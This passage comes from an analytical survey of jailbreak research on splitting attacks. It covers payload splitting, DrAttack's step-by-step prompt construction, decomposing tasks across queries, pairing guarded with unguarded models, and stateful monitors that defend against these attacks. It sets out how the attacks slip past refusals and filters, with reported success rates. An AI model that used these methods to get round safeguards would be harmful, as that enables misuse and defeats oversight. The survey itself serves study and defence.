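Researchers also disagree about what a defence has to achieve. Jain and colleagues argue that a defence is worthwhile if it makes attacks require much more computation. They also argue that testers should usually assume that the attacker can't see the defence's weights, since an attacker with the target model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence offers no real security if an attacker with a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Jain and colleagues'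 position makes sense for a company that hosts its own model, but their optimism about simple filters depended on attackers continuing to use slow, clumsy optimisers. They warned at the time that optimisers could improve.

Expert testing suggests that some developers have made attacks substantially more time-consuming. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described two models released six months apart, the second of which took 40 times as much expert time to jailbreak for help with biological misuse. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which is still within reach of a determined attacker with the right skills.

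The added protection also varies by type of misuse. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He attributes the gains to developers' work on safeguards, because a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks.

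## Splitting a request inside one prompt

Unlike an adversarial suffix, prompt splitting hides the request itself, and because the pieces are ordinary words, a perplexity filter has little to detect.

### Payload splitting

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, borrowed the idea from malware, which can get past security software by arriving in pieces that each look harmless. They noticed that chatbots had become good enough at following instructions to behave like simple programs, storing text in named variables, joining those variables and carrying out steps in order. An attacker could spread a request over several variables and have the model join them. In the bakery example, one variable would hold "the recipe for" and another "your lemon cake".

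Terminology for this technique varies. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), which reports on a prompt-hacking competition, also lists the names "token smuggling" and "fragmentation concatenation attack". *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) uses "payload splitting" more broadly, to include attacks spread over several messages.

Kang and colleagues tested the attack on OpenAI's safeguards with 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. An attempt succeeded if it got past the input and output filters and the model gave a useful reply. Thirteen scenarios, including all five scams, succeeded without any attack. Splitting the request worked on 11 of the other 12, or 92%.

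That is a small test, and it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. The researchers wrote the prompts by hand, with up to nine attempts at each, and their published examples also ask the model to imagine a chatbot without filters. OpenAI later blocked many of the specific prompts, although Kang and colleagues report that modified versions still worked.

They also argued that input filters have a basic limitation, because in general the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it. This is true of arbitrary programs, but joining two pieces of text is easy to predict, and a filter that is itself a capable language model can join them just as the target does. The argument is more convincing for filters much weaker than the model they protect.

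### How DrAttack builds a prompt

Payload splitting openly tells the model to join the pieces. Li and colleagues, who developed DrAttack, expected a well-trained model to see through this, since it has to work out how the phrases relate and may recognise the request as it does so. DrAttack instead gives the model a harmless example to imitate. Suppose the customer wants the bot to "write out the recipe for the house lemon cake":

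1. GPT-4 analyses the grammar of the sentence, and the software groups neighbouring words into phrases, such as "write out", "the recipe" and "the house lemon cake". It labels each phrase by its role in the sentence.
2. GPT-4 replaces as few phrases as possible to produce a harmless request with the same structure, such as "write out the recipe for a plain omelette". The target model answers this one willingly.
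3. The attack prompt shows how the omelette phrases fit together and what answer followed. It then supplies the lemon cake phrases separately, and the bot has to infer the request by following the pattern.
4. The software tries synonyms for the nouns and verbs, such as "method" for "recipe", and keeps the wording that gets the best reply.

The synonym search needs only black-box access. It uses a separate model to turn each text into an embedding, and measures how alike two texts are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The software discards any rewording whose similarity to the original request is below 0.9. It then looks for the reply with the lowest value of

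score = cos(reply, opposite answer) − cos(reply, expected answer)

The attacker doesn't have the recipe, so the expected answer is only a stand-in, such as "Here is the recipe for the house lemon cake". Swapping a word for its antonym gives the opposite answer, perhaps "Here is how to hide the recipe". The expected answer is used much like the target opening in GCG, but DrAttack compares it with a finished reply instead of calculating its probability.

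### Refusal probability

Li and colleagues first tested the idea on Llama 2 and Vicuna, where they could read the token probabilities. They averaged the probabilities that the models gave to the first five tokens of typical refusals. Harmful requests sent whole consistently drew refusals such as "Sorry", but splitting the same requests into fragments made the refusal tokens much less likely.

This is evidence that fragmentation weakens refusal, but a model that doesn't refuse may still not answer. A model confused by the fragments would also be less likely to say "Sorry". Li and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced attention to harmful combinations of words, but this experiment measured only output probabilities, not attention.

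### Results on nine models

For the main test, Li and colleagues used the first 100 harmful behaviours in AdvBench. A GPT model and student volunteers both judged the replies. The last column gives the best result, as judged by the volunteers, among six other attacks, including GCG and PAIR.

| Target model | DrAttack, GPT judge | DrAttack, human judges | Best other attack, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
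| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 84% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 63% | 80% | 15% |
| Claude Instant 1.3 | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 2 | 27% | 26% | 11% |
| Gemini Pro | 79% | 80% | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 98% | 96% |
| Vicuna-13B | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 37% | 41% |
| Llama-2-13B | 62% | 44% | 42% |

DrAttack's main result is an 80% success rate on GPT-4, 65 percentage points above the best earlier method, though the lead is 50 points under the GPT judge. DrAttack had little or no advantage on the open models, where white-box attacks such as GCG already did well. The table's rates for Claude 2 and Vicuna-13B are less certain than they look, because an appendix to the same paper gives different human-judged rates of 64% and 97%, respectively.

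DrAttack's lead over PAIR on GPT-4 depends on the test. In the main experiment, PAIR succeeded on only 6% of requests, with default settings and a single run. On JailbreakBench, which uses different requests, and with a later version of GPT-4, PAIR reached 52% and DrAttack 75%. On GPT-3.5, PAIR led, 74% to 56%. DrAttack did much worse on MasterKey, a set of requests with different sentence structures from AdvBench's. It succeeded on 24% of those requests to GPT-4, compared with 4% for PAIR.

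Li and colleagues report that DrAttack needs about 15 queries to the target model, well below PAIR's limit of 90. That count excludes the attacker's use of GPT-4 to parse the request, write the harmless version and suggest synonyms.

### Where the judges disagreed

Human volunteers scored the attack's success rate on GPT-4 17 points higher than the GPT judge did. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to models adding a disclaimer after harmful content, which leads the GPT judge to mark the reply as safe. That can't explain the results for Llama 2, where the GPT judge counted more successes than the volunteers did. They also mention that harmful-sounding words can lead the GPT judge to count an irrelevant or harmless reply as a success, which is a more likely reason for the Llama 2 gap.

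The human figures are also biased, because a reply counted as harmful if even one volunteer marked it so. Both kinds of judge rated whether the text was harmful, dangerous, toxic or unsafe, not whether it would help anyone carry out the request. One reply shown to the volunteers as an example of harmful text listed generic steps for exploiting software, including a script that "leverages the features of broccoli". The odd wording seems to come from DrAttack's optional word game, which replaces nouns with code words. By the judges' standard, the bakery's bot could fail the test by giving a vague list of baking steps that nobody could use to make the house cake.

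To check the quality of the replies, Li and colleagues measured their embedding similarity to an uncensored model's replies to the original request. The similarity was about the same as for other black-box attacks. This is weak evidence that the answers were equally useful, because embedding similarity mostly shows that two texts are about the same thing.

### Which parts of DrAttack matter

Li and colleagues tested the synonym search and the splitting separately. On the more powerful models, most of the success came from splitting and reassembly, and the synonyms added less. Trying more synonyms for each phrase helped only slightly.

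DrAttack's success depended heavily on the harmless example. The attack worked best when the example resembled the real request in meaning and structure, as the omelette recipe resembles the cake recipe, and less well when the example was unrelated. Success also rose when the example's answer was organised in steps and opened with "Sure, here is". The attack may therefore work partly by showing the model a cooperative answer to copy, as well as by hiding the request. These experiments can't separate the two effects, because none pairs the harmless example with a real request left whole.

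Splitting can only hide harm that comes from combining phrases, so DrAttack tends to fail when a single phrase gives the request away. Li and colleagues found that some explicit sexual terms led to a refusal wherever they appeared in the prompt, and that a specific phrase without good synonyms was hard to disguise.

### Catching the reassembled answer

Glukhov and colleagues point out that output filters could greatly limit both payload splitting and DrAttack, because the complete forbidden answer still appears in one reply. The filter doesn't need to detect how the prompt worked.

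Early output filters often missed the answer even though it was present in the model's reply. Kang and colleagues' attacks got past OpenAI's output filter in 2023, and when Li and colleagues applied OpenAI's moderation tool to the replies, DrAttack's success rate fell only slightly. That tool checks for 11 categories of content, such as violence, hate speech and harassment, so it may not have been suited to instructions for other crimes.

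Two input defences, a perplexity filter and RA-LLM, did no better. RA-LLM deletes random tokens from the prompt to see whether an attack stops working.

Li and colleagues argued that companies rarely filter output because users would have to wait for the whole reply to be written and checked. That objection is now much weaker because Anthropic's later classifiers check a reply as the model writes it. An attacker can respond to output filtering by asking for the answer in a disguised form, but the model then has to reassemble the request and encode the answer correctly, and the attacker has to decode it.

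Output filters are less useful when the hidden instruction doesn't produce forbidden text. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes fragments of an instruction scattered through the résumés that a screening agent reads. When the agent puts them together, they form an instruction to rate a candidate highly. The resulting favourable assessment looks much like any other.

Attackers can also put the fragments in images. In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed pictures of subquestions with pictures of unrelated questions and achieved average success rates of 48% to 58% on three Qwen3-VL models.

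### Splitting attacks on newer models

DrAttack kept working on OpenAI's models through mid-2024, though the models tested are now old. Li and colleagues report success rates of 73% on GPT-4 Turbo, 77% on GPT-4o and 70% on GPT-4o mini, compared with 80% on the 2023 version of GPT-4.

More recent evidence comes mainly from related attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 19 attacks, though not DrAttack. One was ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task. In the DrAttack experiments, ReNeLLM was the most successful of the other attacks on GPT-4. In Luo and Han's tests, with up to 80 queries per request, it succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o but only 12% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a code-completion task, succeeded on 97% and 24% respectively, with up to 36 queries. SeqBreak, which also uses a disguise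 template, still succeeded on 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han switched off reasoning in the target models, which may have affected their resistance.

Fixed disguises rarely work against the newest models with published results. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested six disguises, including payload splitting, ciphers and role-play, on two Anthropic models. Each model received 46,956 attempts. A panel of judge models confirmed 80 successes on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco concludes that such static obfuscation is almost fully neutralised.

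He doesn't give a separate success rate for payload splitting, but the totals limit how high it could be. If each disguise accounted for a sixth of the attempts and every success came from payload splitting, its success rate would be only about 1% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. The tests didn't include the output filters that a company might add.

The result doesn't establish how well DrAttack would work on these models. Franco's disguises apply the same transformation to every request, whatever the target replies, whereas DrAttack writes a new example for each request and uses the replies to choose synonyms. In the same study, attacks that revised their prompts based on the target's replies succeeded far more often than the fixed disguises.

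## Splitting a task across separate queries

In task decomposition, the operator may be willing to give every answer, and the harm comes only from combining them. Researchers therefore can't measure an attack's success by having a judge score a single reply. Some have measured how much the attacker learns, and others have measured how many more tasks the attacker can complete.

### Measuring what the answers give away

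Glukhov and colleagues measure what the attacker learns. Their quantity, impermissible information leakage, compares the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after the attack:

leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

Suppose the bakery's staff are planning a surprise party for the owner, and have told the bot not to reveal the date. The owner has heard only that it will be in the back room on one of the first eight days of June, so each day has a probability of 1/8. The party is on 6 June, and the room has no other bookings. Posing as a customer, the owner asks three questions in separate conversations:

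1. Is the back room free from 1 to 4 June? The bot says yes, so the party is on one of the last four days.
2. Is it free on both 5 and 6 June? The bot says no, so the party is on one of those two days.
3. Is it free on 5 June? The bot says yes, so the party is on 6 June.

Each answer halves the number of possible dates, which makes it worth one bit of information. Three bits are enough to pick one day out of eight, because 2³ = 8. With logarithms to base 2, the leakage grows as follows:

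| Answers so far | Possible dates | Confidence in 6 June | Bits gained | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The leakage rises faster than the number of bits because the formula multiplies the bits by the attacker's final confidence. Without this weighting, a rise in confidence from 0.1% to 0.9% would count the same as a rise from 10% to 90%, because both are ninefold. Glukhov and colleagues added it because only the second rise leaves the attacker confident enough to act on the answer. With the weighting, the leakage is 0.03 for the first rise and 2.85 for the second.

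The third answer reveals the date only to someone who already has the first two, since on its own it rules out just one of the eight days. A filter that receives only the third question cannot distinguish a person who has the earlier answers from one who doesn't.

To test real models, Glukhov and colleagues used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A small attacking model tried to answer them with help from a larger target model, while a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered the questions and replies. They used only biology and chemistry questions that the classifier flagged as unsafe, and compared decomposition with a version of PAIR.

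| Attacking model | Subject | Leakage, decomposition | Leakage, PAIR | Flags per attack, decomposition | Flags per attack, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama-8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more information than PAIR in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could be due to chance. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR does worse because it needs a single prompt that both gets past the filters and draws out a clear answer, whereas decomposition gains some information from each reply.

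In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025, previously titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that WMDP is a poor test of misuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing, so an attacker would have had no reason to split them. The Llama Guard filter did give the attack something to evade, but the experiment provides little evidence about questions that a frontier model would refuse.

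### The cost of limiting leakage

Glukhov and colleagues also worked out how an operator could guarantee a limit on leakage. In one scheme, the operator withholds replies at random. If the most revealing question would leak 1 unit on average and the limit is 0.1, the bot answers one time in ten, even when honest customers ask the same kinds of question.

An attacker can extract more information by asking many questions. Under favourable assumptions about how the answers are related, the limits on leakage for each question add up. To keep the total for twelve questions below 0.1, the bot could leak only about 0.008 on each.

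Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism with such a limit also restricts what an honest user can learn, most severely when that user wants the same information as the attacker. For the calculation, an operator would also have to guess which questions are dangerous and what attackers already know.

### Combining a guarded model with an unguarded one

The owner needed only simple logic to combine the answers about the back room. For harder tasks, an attacker can have a second model combine them. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a strong, guarded model, which did the difficult but harmless work, with a weak model that rarely refuses.

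"Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models" tested four kinds of task. For insecure code and explicit images, a person decided how to divide the work. The strong model produced an ordinary program or picture, and the weak model made the harmful change. For hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, the weak model divided the work. It proposed three harmless tasks related to the real one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the real task.

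In the bakery example, the second method would mean asking the bot for recipes for an orange sponge, a lime loaf and an almond cake, then using them to work out the lemon cake recipe. None of the three is part of the lemon cake recipe, so "decomposition" describes this method only loosely.

In the table, the strong model is DALL-E 3 for images and Claude 3 Opus for everything else. For a model "alone", the table gives the better result from either doing the whole task at once or, where possible, dividing it and doing every part itself.

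| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate vulnerability | Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a deliberate vulnerability | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Code with a deliberate vulnerability | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Explicit images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
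| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| Explicit images, yoga | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12.0% | 1.0% | 54.0% |
| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus together also did better on the tweets than either did alone, by 5% when the tweets had to influence one person and by 33% when the same tweets had to influence two.

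When working alone, the Claude models nearly always refused to write the insecure code, while most of the weak models nearly always tried but often got it wrong. Splitting the task using only one model made little difference to the code and script results, so the gain came mostly from combining models with different strengths.

The paper's most prominent result is the jump from about 3% to 43% for Llama 2 70B, but that result comes from the most favourable pairing. Mixtral gained only 6 points on the same task.

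The percentages also rest on fairly indirect evidence. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 judged the results. GPT-4 also simulated the people whom the tweets were meant to influence. The researchers labelled the images themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. They didn't try hard to jailbreak the strong models, and they say a good jailbreak might have beaten the combination on some tasks.

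### Misuse uplift and the BSD questions

Brown and colleagues turned the comparison with the weak model into a formal measure, called misuse uplift:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share of them that the attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak unguarded model completes when asked directly. If the weak model completes 30% of the tasks and the attacker completes 50%, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

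Measuring uplift requires tasks that the weak model can't do and the guarded model won't do. Brown and colleagues found that existing tests failed one condition or the other, so they built a pipeline called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) to produce new ones:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, which gave 4,800 candidates.
2. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 answered the candidates. The researchers kept the 4,042 on which all three agreed, and treated the agreed answer as correct.
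3. They kept the 1,227 that safety-trained Claude models refused.
4. They removed questions that two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, could answer. The remaining questions had defeated these models in at least four of five runs.

This left 50 biology questions. The starting number is uncertain, because an appendix describes three rounds of generation totaling 7,500 candidates. On either count, at most about 1% survived. The answer key is also only a consensus among three models, which could all be wrong about the same question.

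### Results with twelve calls per question

Brown and colleagues then ran several attacks on seven guarded models, allowing each attack twelve calls to the target per question. In the decomposition attack, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the subquestions and chose the final answer. An improved version used more subquestions and a decomposer trained on 700 harmless exam questions that o3-mini had divided up. The table compares both versions with the best of four conventional jailbreaks, including PAIR and Crescendo.

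| Target model | Direct request | Best conventional jailbreak | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
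| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |

Decomposition had a large advantage over conventional jailbreaks on GPT-5, and the improved version also had one on o3. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a conventional jailbreak did as well or better. Brown and colleagues also claim that decomposition did best on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in their own figures one jailbreak scored slightly higher, at 46.7% against 46.0%.

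They attribute the pattern to how often the target model answers the subquestions. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them, compared with about 1% of the original questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% of the subquestions and 3% of the original questions. Getting answers to nearly half the subquestions is a large gain for an attacker when the model refuses almost every direct request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered many of the original questions without any attack, so a jailbreak needed to overcome only the remaining refusals, after which a strong model answered the whole question. With decomposition, Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, did the final reasoning.

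Decomposition has a larger advantage on GPT-5, however, mainly because conventional jailbreaks work so badly there, not because of compliance with subquestions. Decomposition did about equally well on GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best jailbreak scored 46.7% on Claude and 18.7% on GPT-5.

### How much GPT-5 contributed

The questions have four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. The best jailbreak on GPT-5 scored lower than that because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

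In decomposition, Qwen2.5-7B can pick an option even if GPT-5 refuses every subquestion. Qwen scored between about 28% and 33% when it wrote and answered its own subquestions, so GPT-5's answers raised the attacker's score by roughly 20 points. That gain is substantial, but much smaller than the 49-point difference between improved decomposition and asking GPT-5 directly.

The test also has only 50 questions, so each is worth 2 percentage points. If the questions are meant to represent dangerous biology in general, the reported error margins of 2 or 3 points are too narrow, because sampling 50 questions gives a standard error of about 7 points when the success rate is near 50%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the advantage on GPT-5, but it could explain most of the other differences between attacks.

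Multiple-choice questions also make the attacker's task easier. The decomposer saw the options and could ask about each one, and recognising the right answer among four is easier than writing it. However, the limit of twelve calls may have made the jailbreaks less effective, since PAIR normally gets up to 90.

Brown and colleagues also made 15 cybersecurity questions with the same pipeline. The uplift on these was smaller, partly because the guarded models refused fewer of them in the first place.

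### The attacker's own model

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and an attacker could run a better one. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with four larger open models, using six subquestions per question. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without that help.

On these questions, an attacker would have scored higher with Qwen3-235B alone than by combining Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5. Qwen3-235B's score may be somewhat inflated, because a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key. Gemini 2.5 was more useful than GPT-5, raising Qwen2.5-72B's score by 20 points and Qwen3-235B's by 12. Llama 3.1-405B and Kimi K2 also showed larger gains, but they refused some questions when asked directly, which lowered their baselines.

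Brown and colleagues argue that the measure remains useful even if open models catch up. A weak model can stand in imperfectly for a person without expertise. A company's service might also run the same model much faster than the attacker could, or give it better tools.

The attacker combines answers to harmless questions, and a more capable guarded model usually gives better ones. In Jones and colleagues' tests on writing vulnerable code, four of the five weak models did best when paired with the strongest version of Claude 3.

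Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, tested this more systematically with 600 harmful goals. A 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed divided each goal into five subquestions and combined the target model's answers. Only the target model varied. Four judge models compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one more useful to an attacker. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, results from larger targets tended to win. These comparisons rank the results but don't show whether any of them would have worked.

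Liao and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk from combining answers:

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

An attacker asks k subquestions, and R is the probability that the combined answers amount to something forbidden. R* is the same probability for an ideal model that has perfectly learned the distribution of answers in its training data. Δ measures how far the real model's answers are from the ideal model's. (This Δ is unrelated to misuse uplift.) As the real model gets better at predicting its training data, Δ shrinks and R has to move closer to R*.

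The bound doesn't imply that larger models are always more dangerous, because R* could be low. It is also loose. With five subquestions, it is uninformative once Δ reaches 0.4, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Δ covers the whole answer rather than one token, so it could easily exceed 0.4 for a long answer.

### Harmful tasks over several turns

Attackers can also work through the parts of a task in a single conversation. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) presents STING, an automated test for AI agents. One model invents a harmless-looking persona and a plan with several phases. Another plays the user and works through the plan one phase at a time, rewording its requests when the agent refuses. Two judge models detect refusals and decide when each phase is complete.

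The STING evaluation used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents with tools, each worded four ways for a total of 176 scenarios. STING could try up to ten plans per scenario, with up to ten turns per plan. The scores below measure how much of a task the agent completed, not how often it succeeded, and are based on checks such as whether it used the right tools in the right order.

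| Target agent | Direct request | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

STING roughly doubled the scores of Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared with direct requests. But STING's score came from the best of the plans it tried, while the direct request got only one attempt. With five plans, the increases for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were within the margin of error. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, did worse than direct requests even with five plans, so extra attempts alone don't guarantee a higher score.

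The agent can see the earlier phases, so STING has as much in common with escalation as with isolated queries. The agent's access to earlier phases may also help a defender. When the researchers added a safety instruction to Qwen3-Next's system prompt, STING's English score fell by 39%, while performance on harmless tasks fell by about 6%. A filter that looked for jailbreaks in each user message reduced STING's score by only 4%. An agent that receives each part in a new session has less context for applying a safety instruction.

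Other attacks, such as CKA-Agent, use the answers to earlier harmless-looking questions to choose later ones. Its developers report success rates of over 95% against commercial models.

### Tasks that don't divide

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) describes decomposition as possible for harmful tasks that divide into permissible parts that ordinary users also request. In other harmful tasks, at least one part reveals the purpose. For example, "send a file" is a harmless instruction to an agent, but someone eventually has to supply the details, and "send the lemon cake recipe to this customer" is not harmless.

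*Hidden in Plain Sight* presents DecompBench, whose researchers expected that tasks from existing benchmarks would not divide naturally, so they built tasks that would from 101 templates. The paper reports that leading agents refused most of the whole tasks but far fewer of the parts. Because the researchers designed the tasks to be divisible, this result doesn't show how many real harmful tasks can be split.

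The attacker also has to know how to divide the task. An expert does this in *Magnet* (2026), which studies how capabilities accumulate across sessions, but an attacker without expertise may not know which questions to ask. The BSD results suggest that how well the task is divided matters, because improved decomposition raised the success rate on o3 from 52.0% to 68.8% without a better model to combine the answers.

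### Refused parts

Splitting a task doesn't always make its parts look harmless. GPT-5 refused or otherwise failed to answer about half of the BSD subquestions. In DecompBench, three guard models classified about 97% of the parts as harmless when they saw each one alone. With six parts per task, a guard model would still flag at least one part in about 17% of tasks if the flagged parts were spread at random.

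In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, 90% of the target models' replies contained no refusal, a higher share than in BSD. The difference is probably due to the questions, since BSD was limited to dangerous biology and Liao and colleagues used a mix of subjects.

They also separated full refusals from partial ones. DeepSeek's chat model fully refused 11.1% of the subquestions. These refusals gave the attacker nothing to combine, and the model's combined results were judged less useful than those of several other models. GPT-5.2 fully refused only 1.8% but partially refused 19.2%. A partial refusal can still contain useful information, and GPT-5.2's combined results remained competitive with the other models'.

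An attacker can try a jailbreak when the model refuses a subquestion. Brown and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1-8B with 126 easier questions, and the success rate rose only from 84% to 87%. They expect the added jailbreak to make the attack easier to detect, since the attacker is again sending the kind of prompt that filters screen for.

### Errors when combining answers

Even if the target answers every subquestion, the attacker can still fail to combine the answers correctly. Brown and colleagues found that decomposition did worse than a direct request on WMDP questions that the target would answer. With decomposition, the strong model no longer receives the whole problem, and the weak model has to work out how to combine the answers.

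Errors also accumulate. If a task needs six answers, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right and correctly used, there is only a 53% chance that all six will be. Overlapping subquestions can reduce this risk by letting the attacker check one answer against another.

The owner's three questions about the party had no such overlap. If the bot had mistakenly said that the back room was free on both 5 and 6 June, the owner would have narrowed the date to 7 or 8 June. A correct answer about 7 June would then have made the owner certain that the party was on 8 June.

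## Defences that look at many queries together

A stateless monitor evaluates each query by its text alone, so it can't block the owner's question about 5 June without also blocking a customer who asks the same thing. A better classifier doesn't help, because the two queries are the same. A stateful monitor evaluates a query together with earlier ones, so it can detect a harmful combination if it groups the right queries.

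### How harmless decomposed queries look

In practice, an attacker's subquestions may differ slightly from ordinary ones. Brown and colleagues, whose BSD questions produced the uplift results for GPT-5, also tested how well a detector can use such differences. They plotted Llama-3-8B's activations on several kinds of prompt in two dimensions. Conventional jailbreaks lay near the BSD questions, which safety-trained models refuse, while decomposed queries mostly lay near WMDP questions, which the same models answer. Splitting a question into more parts made the queries look more harmless.

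A two-dimensional map can distort the distances between high-dimensional vectors, so the detection scores are better evidence. The detector had to separate prompts made from BSD questions, which counted as unsafe, from prompts made the same way from WMDP questions, which counted as safe. The score, AUC, is the probability that the detector ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

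| Detector | AUC on jailbreaks | AUC on decomposed queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on a fifth of the prompts | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Although the trained detector had learned from the same attacks it faced in the test, it ranked a decomposed query wrongly about one time in four. Its score of 0.76 is still well above chance, so these subquestions carried some trace of the dangerous questions they came from.

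### Grouping queries and adding up the evidence

Several weak traces together may justify a closer look when one would not. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that combines them across accounts. It handles each new query as follows:

1. A standard monitor gives the query a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The software turns the query and its conversation into an embedding, and finds the group of earlier queries with the most similar average embedding. If no group is similar enough, the query starts a new one.
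3. The software adds the query and its score to the group's record, leaving out duplicates.
4. If the query's own score is high, or the group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model examines the query alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the group and decides whether to allow it.
5. All other queries go straight to the target model.

The language model examines a group when its k highest suspicion scores add up to more than a threshold and each exceeds a minimum. Suppose k is 3 and the threshold is 1. The owner's three questions about the back room score 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, so none would trigger a standard monitor. Their total is 1.05, so the language model examines all three before the bot answers the last one. Three unrelated customers asking about the same week would produce the same total, and the language model might have only the text to tell the two cases apart.

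The monitor has to do this without slowing the service. Regrouping all earlier conversations after each query would take work proportional to the square of their number. The monitor instead compares the query only with the average of each group, which is much faster, and the language model examines few queries. The monitor adds negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

### Monitoring one account

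The BSD study assumes that the service can trace queries to a single user, which makes grouping simpler. A basic per-user monitor examines the user's most recent queries, but a classifier can process fewer than 100 at once. The monitor therefore works badly when only a small share of the user's queries are harmful.

Brown and colleagues instead keep a buffer of up to 30 queries with the highest suspicion scores, however old they are. A classifier examines the buffer after each new query and blocks the user if it detects a pattern of misuse. In tests with 10 to 400 queries per user, the buffer raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, apparently because the larger model was better at connecting the queries. The method adds only one classifier call per query and a little storage.

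False alarms are a more serious problem. When one query in 100 was harmful and the monitor was set to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13% of its flags were correct, compared with 1.5% for a detector that judged each query separately. The other 87% of the monitor's flags were wrong. The study's results list this figure as a false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of innocent users who get flagged, which could be far lower, depending on how many users are innocent.

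### Monitoring one conversation

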